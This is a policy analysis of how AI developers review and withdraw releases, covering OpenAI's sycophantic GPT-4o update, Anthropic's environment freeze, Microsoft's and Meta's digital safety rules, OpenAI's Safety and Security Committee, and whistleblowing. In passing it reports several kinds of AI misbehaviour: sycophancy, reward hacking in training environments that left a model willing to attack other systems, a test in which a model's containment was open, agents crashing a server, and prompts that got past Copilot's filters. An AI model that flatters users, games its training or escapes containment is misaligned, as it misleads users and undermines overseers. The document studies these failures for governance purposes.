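| Before launch | Standard tests looked good, and a small group of users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decided to launch. |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completed the rollout. |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the harm. |
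| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its full explanation. |

The testers had not specifically reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for it. The people deciding gave more weight to good scores and happy users than to a few experts' vague feeling that something was wrong.

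OpenAI later said this was the wrong call. The evidence in favour was weaker than it looked, because some of it measured user approval, which the model had been partly trained to win. The update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI then gave the new model to a small group of users and measured, among other things, how often they pressed the same buttons.

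OpenAI had also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. It thought that together they might have weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Reviewing each change by itself could therefore have missed the problem. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not proactively announce it, although ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

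Before this episode, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. Afterward, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' impressions even if trials with users looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an extra trial with volunteers.

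This was the right change, but OpenAI did not say who would make the decision or how many uneasy testers would be enough to stop a launch. Testers often dislike something about a new model, and a company that stopped every time would rarely release anything. A workable rule would be to delay the launch when an expert objects, until someone has designed and run a test for the suspected problem. For sycophancy, testers could have given the model a series of bad plans and counted how often it praised them. That might have taken a few days, about as long as the faulty update was in use.

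### Reopening a release decision

OpenAI could undo its mistake quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the previous version. Microsoft, by contrast, published Fara-7B, a small model that operates a computer, as an open-weight model, so anyone can download and keep a copy. If Microsoft found a serious fault, it could stop offering the model but could not recall the copies. Reviewers should demand stronger evidence before approving releases like this, because the first decision is close to final.

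For other products, withdrawing a feature should be easier than releasing it. A senior engineer on duty should be able to take a feature offline without waiting for a committee to meet, because a few hours of unnecessary downtime usually do less damage than a few hours of a dangerous fault. Restoring the feature should require a new decision by the review body, which can ask why the first review missed the fault and whether other products share it.

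If hospital staff rely on an AI system to sort urgent messages, switching it off without warning could hurt patients. The original approval should include a plan for what will replace the system in an emergency, and staff should have practised the change.

The review body also needs to know about faults that never lead to a withdrawal. OpenAI promises to record which changes would invalidate its reasoning, and a company could turn such a record into triggers for a new review. For instance, it might reopen the decision if an outside researcher repeatedly defeats a safeguard that the approval relied on, or if reports of the same harm double in a month. Without such triggers, the product team will have to judge which problems are serious enough to report.

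Microsoft continues some checks after release. The team behind a web agent that answers customers' questions introduces changes in stages, so that it can pause or reverse them, and halts deployment if the agent fails automated quality tests. Microsoft also uses lessons from incidents to change safeguards and policies across the company. But it describes no point at which an incident sends a product back to the people who approved it. Its retests of frontier models come closest, but they happen on a six-month schedule rather than in response to incidents.

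### What continuous review costs

There are serious arguments against this extra checking. Researchers try many things that fail, and they would try fewer things if each experiment needed approval. More reviews can also blur responsibility because more people may rely on somebody else to catch a mistake, as Schuett and colleagues warned.

Anthropic's experience supports both complaints. In April 2026 it froze changes to its main training environments for roughly a month because its staff were creating them faster than its systems could check them. After the summer's incidents, it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and also paused external cyber tests of unreleased models. Stopping those tests cut off evidence about whether the models were safe, so the delay had drawbacks for safety as well as speed.

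Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the internet connection was open, though either could have checked it before the tests. During training, Anthropic's automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing such warnings.

During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks and ways for a model to cheat, and readmitted them only after repair. When it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, the model became willing to attack other systems in simulations. Anthropic suspects that its repairs prevented worse incidents. The experiment makes that plausible, although no one can check what would have happened without the freeze.

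The usual reply to the objection is that companies can match the amount of review to the risk, as Microsoft and Meta try to do for product launches. Stix and colleagues limited their proposal to highly advanced systems for this reason. Anthropic's rules for outside testers likewise apply to cyber tests with reduced safeguards, and ordinary customers don't have to follow them.

Scaling review to risk mostly answers the complaint about speed, but it depends on ranking the risks correctly. Anthropic admitted in July that capture-the-flag exercises against made-up companies "may appear to be low-risk". A system that scaled review to apparent risk could have given them the lightest check. It would be safer to rank an activity by what the model could do if the containment failed. By that standard, a test that gives a capable model instructions to attack and no cyber safeguards belongs near the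 top, even if the target is fictional.

The check can still be quick. Confirming that a machine can't reach the internet takes far less time than searching roughly 481 million transcripts for other incidents, as Anthropic did afterwards. To keep responsibility clear, the company could name one person for each stage who must sign that the check took place: the head of the test before it starts, the manager of the internal tool before staff use it, and the product's owner after launch. If an outside supplier runs the test, someone at the AI company should sign as well, because the company's model is the one that would get out.

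## Why the remit widens from release decisions to digital safety

A chatbot can pass every test in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and still encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts or help a scammer impersonate someone's daughter. Technology companies had digital safety teams working on problems like these long before they had chatbots. Some are now bringing that work closer to the review of AI products, which changes what reviewers have to look for and who needs to take part.

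### Harms that capability tests miss

Sexual images of children are illegal and no failure rate is acceptable, so Microsoft began its safety work on the MAI-Image models with the training data. Staff filtered out child abuse imagery to make the models less likely to learn to depict it. They tested the first model without safeguards, then with filters on both requests and generated images, and then examined child safety separately. A harmless request such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images that included children, even though the request didn't mention them. Microsoft made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would also block some innocent images.

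For the second model, staff looked through more than 2,000 test images and found only a few that might be harmful. These were ambiguous, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. A sample of that size can still miss rare failures, so the filters have to keep working after release.

Self-harm is harder to filter because the danger depends on who is asking. In February 2024, Microsoft's assistant Copilot gave dismissive and taunting replies to people discussing suicide. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the replies to prompts that got past the safety filters. Microsoft investigated and strengthened the filters.

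Users who become emotionally dependent on a product may not complain, because they like it. People also bring personal problems to assistants that companies built for other purposes. Microsoft studied 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) pointed out that chatbots "weren't designed for this kind of emotional support". In Microsoft's usage data, nearly one in five health-related conversations are about the user's own symptoms.

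Victims of fraud and impersonation may never have used the AI product involved. Microsoft attaches watermarks and records of origin to AI-generated content so that others can identify fakes, but these help only if somebody checks them. The company also acts against fraud outside the release process. In 2025, its Digital Crimes Unit worked with police to break up a network that used AI in technical-support scams against older people.

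Reviewers therefore need different evidence for each harm. Satisfied users tell them little about dependence and nothing about fraud.

### One executive and several teams at Microsoft

Microsoft started moving its digital safety and AI staff closer together in 2021, the same year that it and OpenAI established the DSB's processes. In a memo to the company's legal department that June, Brad Smith (2021) placed the teams for responsible AI, digital safety and accessibility compliance under the chief privacy officer. He expected new regulation in all these fields and wanted the company ready to comply on the day each law took effect.

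The digital safety job was still mainly about content. Courtney Gregoire, the previous Chief Digital Safety Officer, worked on illegal and harmful online material and chaired an industry forum against terrorism, according to GIFCT's *Courtney Gregoire*.

GeekWire reported that Microsoft created a Trusted Technology Group in 2025 by combining its privacy and safety group, the Office of Responsible AI and a team working on fundamental rights. By 2026 the new group also worked on accessibility and on keeping the business running in emergencies.

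The Family Online Safety Institute's biography of Mike Jackson lists him as Microsoft's interim Chief Digital Safety Officer as well as its head of AI governance and AI legal work. His team was responsible for protecting people from harmful and illegal content, and for making sure that AI products had safeguards for children and other vulnerable users. Microsoft gave him the digital safety job permanently in 2026. GeekWire described the AI governance post as a previous role, so he may no longer hold both.

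None of this shows that Microsoft has merged its review bodies. Microsoft's *Human Rights Transparency Report* (2025) deals with responsible AI separately from digital safety and privacy. The Digital Safety Office also has its own staff, who work on regulation and harmful content, according to FOSI's *Liz Thomas*. One executive can run two offices with different rules. Sharing an executive makes it easier to pass cases between them, but whatever that person tends to overlook will also affect both.

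### What Microsoft's two policies require

Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy is an internal policy, one of the scenario requirements in its Responsible AI Standard. It covers AI interactions that involve open-ended conversation, memory and personalisation across sessions, and limits human-like behaviour and emotional entanglement. To carry out the policy, Microsoft uses safeguards such as standing instructions to the model, classifiers that detect dangerous content, and set responses to signs of self-harm. It also restricts access by age and offers parental controls.

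The design guidance in Microsoft's *Responsible AI* advises designers not to suggest that an AI system has emotions, consciousness or social bonds, and to use the first person only when it is "functional and factual". A chatbot could say "I found three articles" but not "I missed you". Users should also understand what an agent will remember and how it will use that information.

Microsoft does not appear to have published a limit on human-like behaviour, or a test for when a user has become too attached. It is talking to academics, campaigners and other companies about how to measure such risks, in a group run by MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Until they agree on a method, reviewers will have to rely largely on judgment.

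Microsoft's Sensitive Interactions Policy may also be weaker than its rules for large-scale dangers. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk under its Frontier Governance Framework that it couldn't sufficiently reduce. Its public descriptions of the policy include no similar promise.

Microsoft published Jackson and Benn's *Safe Participation Framework* in September 2026. It is a public statement about young people's use of all the company's consumer products, including ones without AI. Its three parts are safety by design, experiences that differ by age, and education.

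Under the first part, staff should identify foreseeable risks from the start and add safeguards in proportion to them. Under the second, everyone must now sign in to Copilot, and Microsoft restricts access for children under 13, or under a higher age where local law requires it. The company directs users to crisis support when it detects a risk of self-harm, reminds them to take breaks and tries to prevent replies that feed delusions. Windows can also pass a signal about a user's age to other companies' apps, so families don't have to set up each app separately. The third part consists mainly of teaching materials, including a guide to AI companions for young people.

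Cari Benn, who signed the framework with Jackson, is Microsoft's chief privacy officer. Her involvement makes sense because a company can't treat 14-year-olds differently without collecting some information about users' ages.

The framework sets no maximum failure rate and names no group with the power to stop a product. A reviewer therefore couldn't use it alone to decide whether a product is ready, though it is useful to parents and regulators who want to know what Microsoft intends. The framework and the Sensitive Interactions Policy also protect different people. The policy covers a 40-year-old who confides in Copilot every night, while the framework covers a child receiving messages from a stranger on Xbox, even if no AI is involved.

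### Meta's chatbot rules

Getting several departments to agree does not ensure that a chatbot is safe. In August 2025, Reuters published the contents of an internal Meta document defining acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules ran to more than 200 pages, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist.

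Meta's chatbot rules permitted romantic or "sensual" conversations with children, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to produce false information if they included a disclaimer. Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz explained in Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that employees and contractors consulted the rules to decide which answers were acceptable. Some of those contractors trained AI models, so a bad rule could shape the chatbot's behaviour.

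Meta removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had questioned, and the company declined to provide the new version.

If the examples were mistakes, three departments and an ethicist failed to catch them. Perhaps each department read only the pages that concerned it and assumed someone else had thought about children, or perhaps people read the section on children and approved it. Either way, approval from another general reviewer would probably have made little difference. Meta needed someone who understood child safety, had read that section and could remove a single rule. It is not publicly known whether any such person took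 part.

The potential audience was large. The *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* from Senator Edward Markey's office cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. But adults can be vulnerable too. Reuters also reported that a flirtatious Meta chatbot had invited a retiree to New York, and that he never made it home. A review limited to risks to minors would not have protected him.

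In October 2025 OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise it. The council's eight outside members included psychologists and researchers who study technology and mental health. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its decisions.

A council like this can provide expertise that a company lacks, and it suits general questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone who seems manic. But it has the usual limits of an outside council, and one at Meta would have helped only if someone had shown it the relevant page.

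### Reasons for a wide remit

Many harms become visible only after people start using a product, as OpenAI found with the flattering GPT-4o update. This is a good argument for monitoring products after release, but a separate team could do that and leave the release board with a narrow remit. Other harms are visible long before launch, as at Meta, where staff had already written down what a chatbot could say to a child.

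A product can also fall under several laws at once. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The ten-count suit relies on consumer protection law, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida also wants the court to bar OpenAI from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

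Several of these claims involve ChatGPT's memory. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI turned the feature on by default, and that it drew users into engaging more and more by simulating a personal connection. A privacy specialist might approve such a feature if users could easily delete their data, while a psychologist might still object that it was too effective at keeping them engaged.

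Coordination between teams could deal with much of this, but it is less useful when their duties conflict, which is probably the best reason for a wide remit. To protect children, a company has to find out which users are children, but to protect privacy, it has to collect as little as possible about everyone. If each team can only approve or reject its own part, the result may depend on which team is more stubborn. A board responsible for both can compare the risks and choose, for example, to estimate age from behaviour before asking anyone for an identity document.

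Separate teams may also handle the same incident. The Copilot replies about suicide were a security problem, because prompts had got around the filters, and a self-harm problem, because of what users read. A security engineer could block those prompts without asking how Copilot should respond to a person in crisis. Microsoft now has a central catalogue of risks, covering security, privacy and psychological harm, and has matched it to the list it uses to rank reported flaws, so teams can recognise when they are working on the same problem. This takes much less work than running a joint board and may be enough for most incidents.

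Companies also have a financial reason to widen review. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the companion service Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters. Other families later sued over the deaths of young users. The lawsuits and public pressure led the company to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats in late 2025, whether or not its chatbots had caused the deaths.

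State governments have since become more active. In December 2025, more than 40 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, about chatbots, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) and the State of Connecticut. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists their requests, including safety tests, proven recall procedures, independent audits and named executives who would be responsible. The attorneys general also wanted companies to separate safety decisions from efforts to increase revenue, 9to5Mac reported.

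At least eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves. The same lawsuits accused OpenAI of creating "cyberhacking agents" that broke into other companies (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). California sued in November, alleging both deceptive safety statements and dangerous models, and its attorney general called OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A company may assign catastrophic risks and harm to users to separate teams, but the states are suing over both in the same case.

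OpenAI disputes these allegations. It replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, so it may have already addressed some of the problems the states describe. But Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over social media addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. The case wasn't about chatbots, but any company that offers one to teenagers will have noticed how large the settlement was.

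Liability explains why companies want to review more kinds of harm, but it is a poor guide to which harms deserve the most attention. It favours people who live where officials are willing to sue, and injuries that a lawyer can trace to one product. A person who slowly loses touch with friends because of a chatbot, for example, may never have a case.

### Reasons against, and a possible compromise

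A wide remit could draw attention away from rare disasters. Suppose one model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing 5,000 deaths, and another product will certainly cause five. The expected number of deaths is the same. But the second product will soon lead to grieving families, news stories and lawsuits, while the first will most likely cause no deaths. A committee that deals with both will hear about the second every week, and may gradually stop preparing for the first.

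This is a serious worry, though there is little public evidence on how often it happens. A narrow remit doesn't guarantee careful attention either. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness team had only catastrophic risks to consider and still had just a week to test GPT-4o. The frequent harms are also real, and a company can learn from them much faster because it sees many examples.

Expertise is a more practical difficulty. Somebody who can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus may know nothing about how adults groom children online. The clinicians who helped Microsoft evaluate Copilot Health came from over two dozen countries, and no standing committee could include that range of knowledge. If a committee votes on everything anyway, most members will follow the one person who understands the subject.

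Lawyers may also gain too much influence. Digital safety involves a lot of law, so somebody with Jackson's legal background is a natural choice to lead it. But reducing a company's liability does not always reduce harm. TechRound (2026) reported that Copilot's terms of use, last updated in October 2025, described it as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people to use it at their own risk. Such a warning might help in court, but it does very little for someone who is already asking Copilot about chest pain. A review body shouldn't count it as a safeguard unless tests show that it changes what users do.

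A company can answer most of these objections by keeping one intake process and dividing the review among specialist panels. A product team would describe its plans once, and staff would send the case to every relevant panel, perhaps one for dangerous capabilities, another for children and mental health, and a third for fraud and privacy. Each panel could set conditions or block the release over issues in its own subject. A small central group would settle conflicts, such as the one between age checks and privacy, and keep a single record of the case.

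The panel on dangerous capabilities should have its own budget and staff, so that handling many chatbot complaints can't use up its time. Lawyers would advise all the panels but wouldn't vote on whether a harm is acceptable.

Microsoft's automatic routing already resembles the intake half of this arrangement, but the company doesn't describe panels with separate powers to block a product. Under this compromise, the right specialists will never see a case that the intake sends to the wrong panel. Several panels could also repeat Meta's mistake, each assuming that another had read the difficult pages. To prevent that, each panel should list the parts it examined and sign only for those, which would show the central group what nobody had read.

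### A companion chatbot with memory

Suppose a company plans to launch a companion chatbot for adults. The app uses a model the company released six months ago and adds a memory of everything users tell it. The company expects two million users a week, including 100,000 who are under 18 despite the age limit.

Reviewers with a narrow remit would first check whether the app makes the model more dangerous. They would find little to worry about, because the model is no better at biology or hacking than before. They might notice that memory lets someone spread a weapons project over many innocent-looking conversations, and require monitoring across sessions. With that condition, they could approve the app within days, and they would have answered the question they were given well.

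A wider review would turn up a different set of problems.

| Harm | What the wider review could find | Possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A user mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks about train times on Thursday. Each message looks harmless to a filter that can't see the other. | Give the filter access to relevant memories |
| Emotional dependence | The companion pleads with users to stay when they say goodnight. | Remove the pleading and add break reminders |
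| Risks to children | A girl whose account gives her age as 20 keeps mentioning her eighth-grade homework. | Act on signs of age as well as the stated age |
| Abuse imagery | The companion can send pictures of its character, which may look like a child. | Fix the character's appearance as adult and check every picture |
| Fraud | Text that a user pastes into the chat plants a false memory of the bank's phone number. | Ask before saving contact or payment details |
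| Impersonation | A man builds a companion from his former girlfriend's photos and messages. | Ban companions based on real private people |
| Sudden withdrawal | Lonely users lose the companion overnight when the company closes the app. | Give notice and prepare support |

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. An engineer could remove the pleading in an afternoon if no employee's bonus depends on how long users stay. Turning memory off by default would also be easy and would avoid one of Florida's complaints about ChatGPT.

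Detecting dependence takes longer because it develops over weeks. The company could simulate 500 users who each have one conversation a day for 30 days, with 20 replies per conversation, or 300,000 replies in total. Staff could read 2% of them in 50 hours, at half a minute each, which is manageable. But a simulated user can't become lonely, so the company would also need a trial with adult volunteers. An eight-week trial would delay the launch by two months and might still be too short.

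False alarms are another problem. Suppose a service has 2 million users and one in 1,000 is in crisis in a given week. A detector that catches 90% of those 2,000 people but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 1,800 correct alerts and almost 20,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 will concern someone in crisis. The company could reasonably show a helpline number to everyone it flags, but it should be far more reluctant to phone a relative or lock an account.

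Age checks raise a similar problem. If the company's software mistakes 3% of the 1.9 million adults for children, 57,000 people will have to prove their age or lose access. Some will give an identity document to an app that also holds details about their marriage, which creates a new privacy risk. Reviewers with the wider remit would have to decide whether protecting 100,000 minors justifies these effects on adults, and a privacy specialist and a child-safety specialist may well disagree.

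The product team will probably ask to drop the volunteer trial, since it causes most of the delay. Reviewers could offer to let the company launch a version without memory while the trial runs. They should be reluctant to drop the trial, because no other part of the review could show before launch whether the companion makes real people dependent on it.

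## How the review body answers to executives, directors and the law

Suppose the reviewers of that companion chatbot insist on the volunteer trial and the product team refuses to wait. Somebody senior to both has to settle the argument, and at a large AI developer this is usually an executive who also wants the product to succeed. If the executive sides with the product team, the reviewers can get their trial only if somebody higher up hears about the dispute and can overrule the decision.

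### Microsoft's chain

Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* describes three levels above the product teams. The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's internal rules and reviews sensitive uses. The Responsible AI Council, led by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, brings business leaders and specialists together to discuss the hardest problems. Above them, a committee of directors, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, provides "oversight and guidance" on responsible AI policies and programmes.

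The directors' committee therefore oversees the system as a whole, and Microsoft doesn't describe it as approving individual releases. The company's description also doesn't specify which cases must go to the council or whether the directors are told when an executive overrules the office.

Under the first version of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, staff prepared a recommendation on the company's most capable models, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) similarly makes recommendations and leadership decides. The main difference is that OpenAI also has a committee of directors that can stop a particular model.

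### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC started out much weaker. When OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, its members were four directors (Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five senior employees, including the heads of preparedness and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine worked for the company, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* described it as unlikely to satisfy critics. These insiders knew the models well, so they were well suited to the committee's first task, improving OpenAI's procedures, but poorly suited to judging whether Altman was following those procedures.

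OpenAI rebuilt the committee that September. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and its members, together with the other directors, could delay a launch until the company had dealt with their concerns.

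heise's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members were also OpenAI directors. It contrasted them with the members of Meta's Oversight Board, who hold no other position at Meta. The comparison is only half fair. Directors have legal authority over a company and outsiders usually don't, which helps explain why the Oversight Board has no say over Meta's models. The new SSC was also free of OpenAI's managers, and that is the independence that matters most when managers and reviewers disagree.

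The SSC has a harder time being independent of OpenAI's financial success. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. CalMatters (2025) reported that the foundation's share was about 26%, worth $130 billion. The SSC is a committee of the foundation, so if it holds back a lucrative model, it may reduce the value of the charity its members govern.

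The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to the restructuring, and they used that position to get the committee's powers in writing. The main terms, from the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), are these:

- The SSC stays in the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.
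- It can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair can't be a director of the business, but can attend all its directors' meetings and must receive the safety information they receive.
- On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must warn the Attorney General before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

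The power to halt a release that passes the thresholds is especially useful because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only catastrophes. The SSC could use it to block a chatbot that makes lonely people dependent on it. Kolter seems to read his remit this broadly. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues" and mentioned people's mental health.

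OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution in which its directors defined the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". A release surely counts, but a decision to restart a risky test might not.

### Who sits on it, and whether it has delayed anything

The two states also wanted at least two OpenAI directors, including the SSC's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had a year to meet this requirement, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). For most of that year, Kolter was the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board.

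Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to have met the condition about seven weeks before the deadline. Axios reported that he was joining the boards of both the business and the nonprofit, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as only a non-voting observer at the business. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

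In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. O'Brien counted four committee members in November 2025, so if they have all stayed, Christiano is the fifth.

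Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one. But in May 2026 he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up a model many other times. He said nobody had pushed back, according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics of the restructuring. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings, though it isn't public which models it delayed, for how long or why.

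A more visible delay came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers raised the concerns. The new version was more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee may have asked for the delay, or staff may have stopped the model before the committee needed to act, which would be a better sign.

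The committee's main weakness is probably time. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. The events before the Hugging Face break-in give an idea of how much they would need to follow:

- On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
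- On 4 July AI agents crashed an internal server.
- On 7 July, after a patch, OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these decisions at the time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. But even with a strong contract, five part-time directors can't stop a test they haven't heard of. They need at least a few staff of their own who read the incident reports every day and can call the chair directly.

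### Four companies compared

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an unusual body, sits at the top of Anthropic's chain of accountability. If the trust asks for an external review, the findings could embarrass Anthropic into changing course, but the trust does not appear to have a published power to stop a model.

Google DeepMind's chain of accountability is the hardest to follow from outside. The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework left whichever governance body the company considered appropriate to judge the safeguards.

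| Company | Who decides on a release | Who can overrule them | Who appoints the members | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates, for the most capable models (2025 rules) | Directors, under their general authority | Managers hire the office's staff; directors choose their own committee | Framework and yearly transparency report |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, after the SAG's recommendation | Directors; the SSC can halt a release | Chief executive or a delegate appoints the SAG; the nonprofit's directors form the SSC | Frameworks and system cards |
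| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (earlier policy) | Directors, under their general authority | The trust helps choose the directors | Policy, Risk Reports and system cards |
| Google DeepMind | A governance body that the framework doesn't name | Google's executives and its parent company's directors | Apparently unpublished | Framework and model cards |

Directors can overrule executives at almost any company, so most of the third column describes ordinary corporate law. OpenAI's entry goes further because the SSC's power covers particular models and OpenAI has promised two states that it will keep that power in place. This is the strongest check of the four on paper, but a company with weaker rules and better-informed directors might catch more problems.

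None of the four routinely publishes what its reviewers recommended. If an executive rejects their advice, the public normally sees only the product.

### Going around the chain

An employee who can't get a problem fixed through the usual channels can write to the directors, a regulator or the press. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tried nearly all of these.

In December 2023 Jones found a way past some of the safeguards in DALL·E 3, the OpenAI image model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI. After more research he decided the problems went deeper, and on 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's directors to suspend the model. Microsoft's legal department demanded, through his manager, that he delete the post. He deleted it and never received an explanation, according to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible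 AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), his letter to Microsoft's directors' committee the following March.

Microsoft and OpenAI both said that Jones's technique had not bypassed their filters. His letter also described how Microsoft handled internal warnings. Reports to the Office of Responsible AI went to an email address shared by five people. Jones received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office didn't forward reports about the product to the team responsible for it.

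Jones asked the directors for independent reviews of the legal department's conduct, the decision to keep marketing risky products without warnings, and the incident reporting process. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission the same day, having already contacted members of Congress and his state's attorney general. Within days of the letters becoming public, Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts he had complained about. His internal post had received more than 70,000 views, but Microsoft had not withdrawn or relabelled the product, so publicity seems to have been more effective than the official route.

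Microsoft has since made it easier to raise such concerns. In November 2025 it added a "Trusted Technology Review" option to its internal reporting portal, which lets employees report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology, anonymously if they wish. The change followed a dispute over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, so it was not a direct response to Jones. It should still help someone in his position, because a report filed in a central system is less likely to be lost than an email. It would help more if serious reports also went to the directors without passing through the legal department.

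In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the SSC, the SAG and another advisory group. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They denied leaking to the press or dealing with outside organisations beyond what their jobs required.

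The letter gives one side of a dispute, and outsiders can't judge from it whether the dismissals were fair. But its request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations makes sense either way. A researcher who has to guess what is permitted will probably avoid much that is, and the SSC will then hear less.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but not to have a review body. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million. The framework must explain the company's internal governance and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months.

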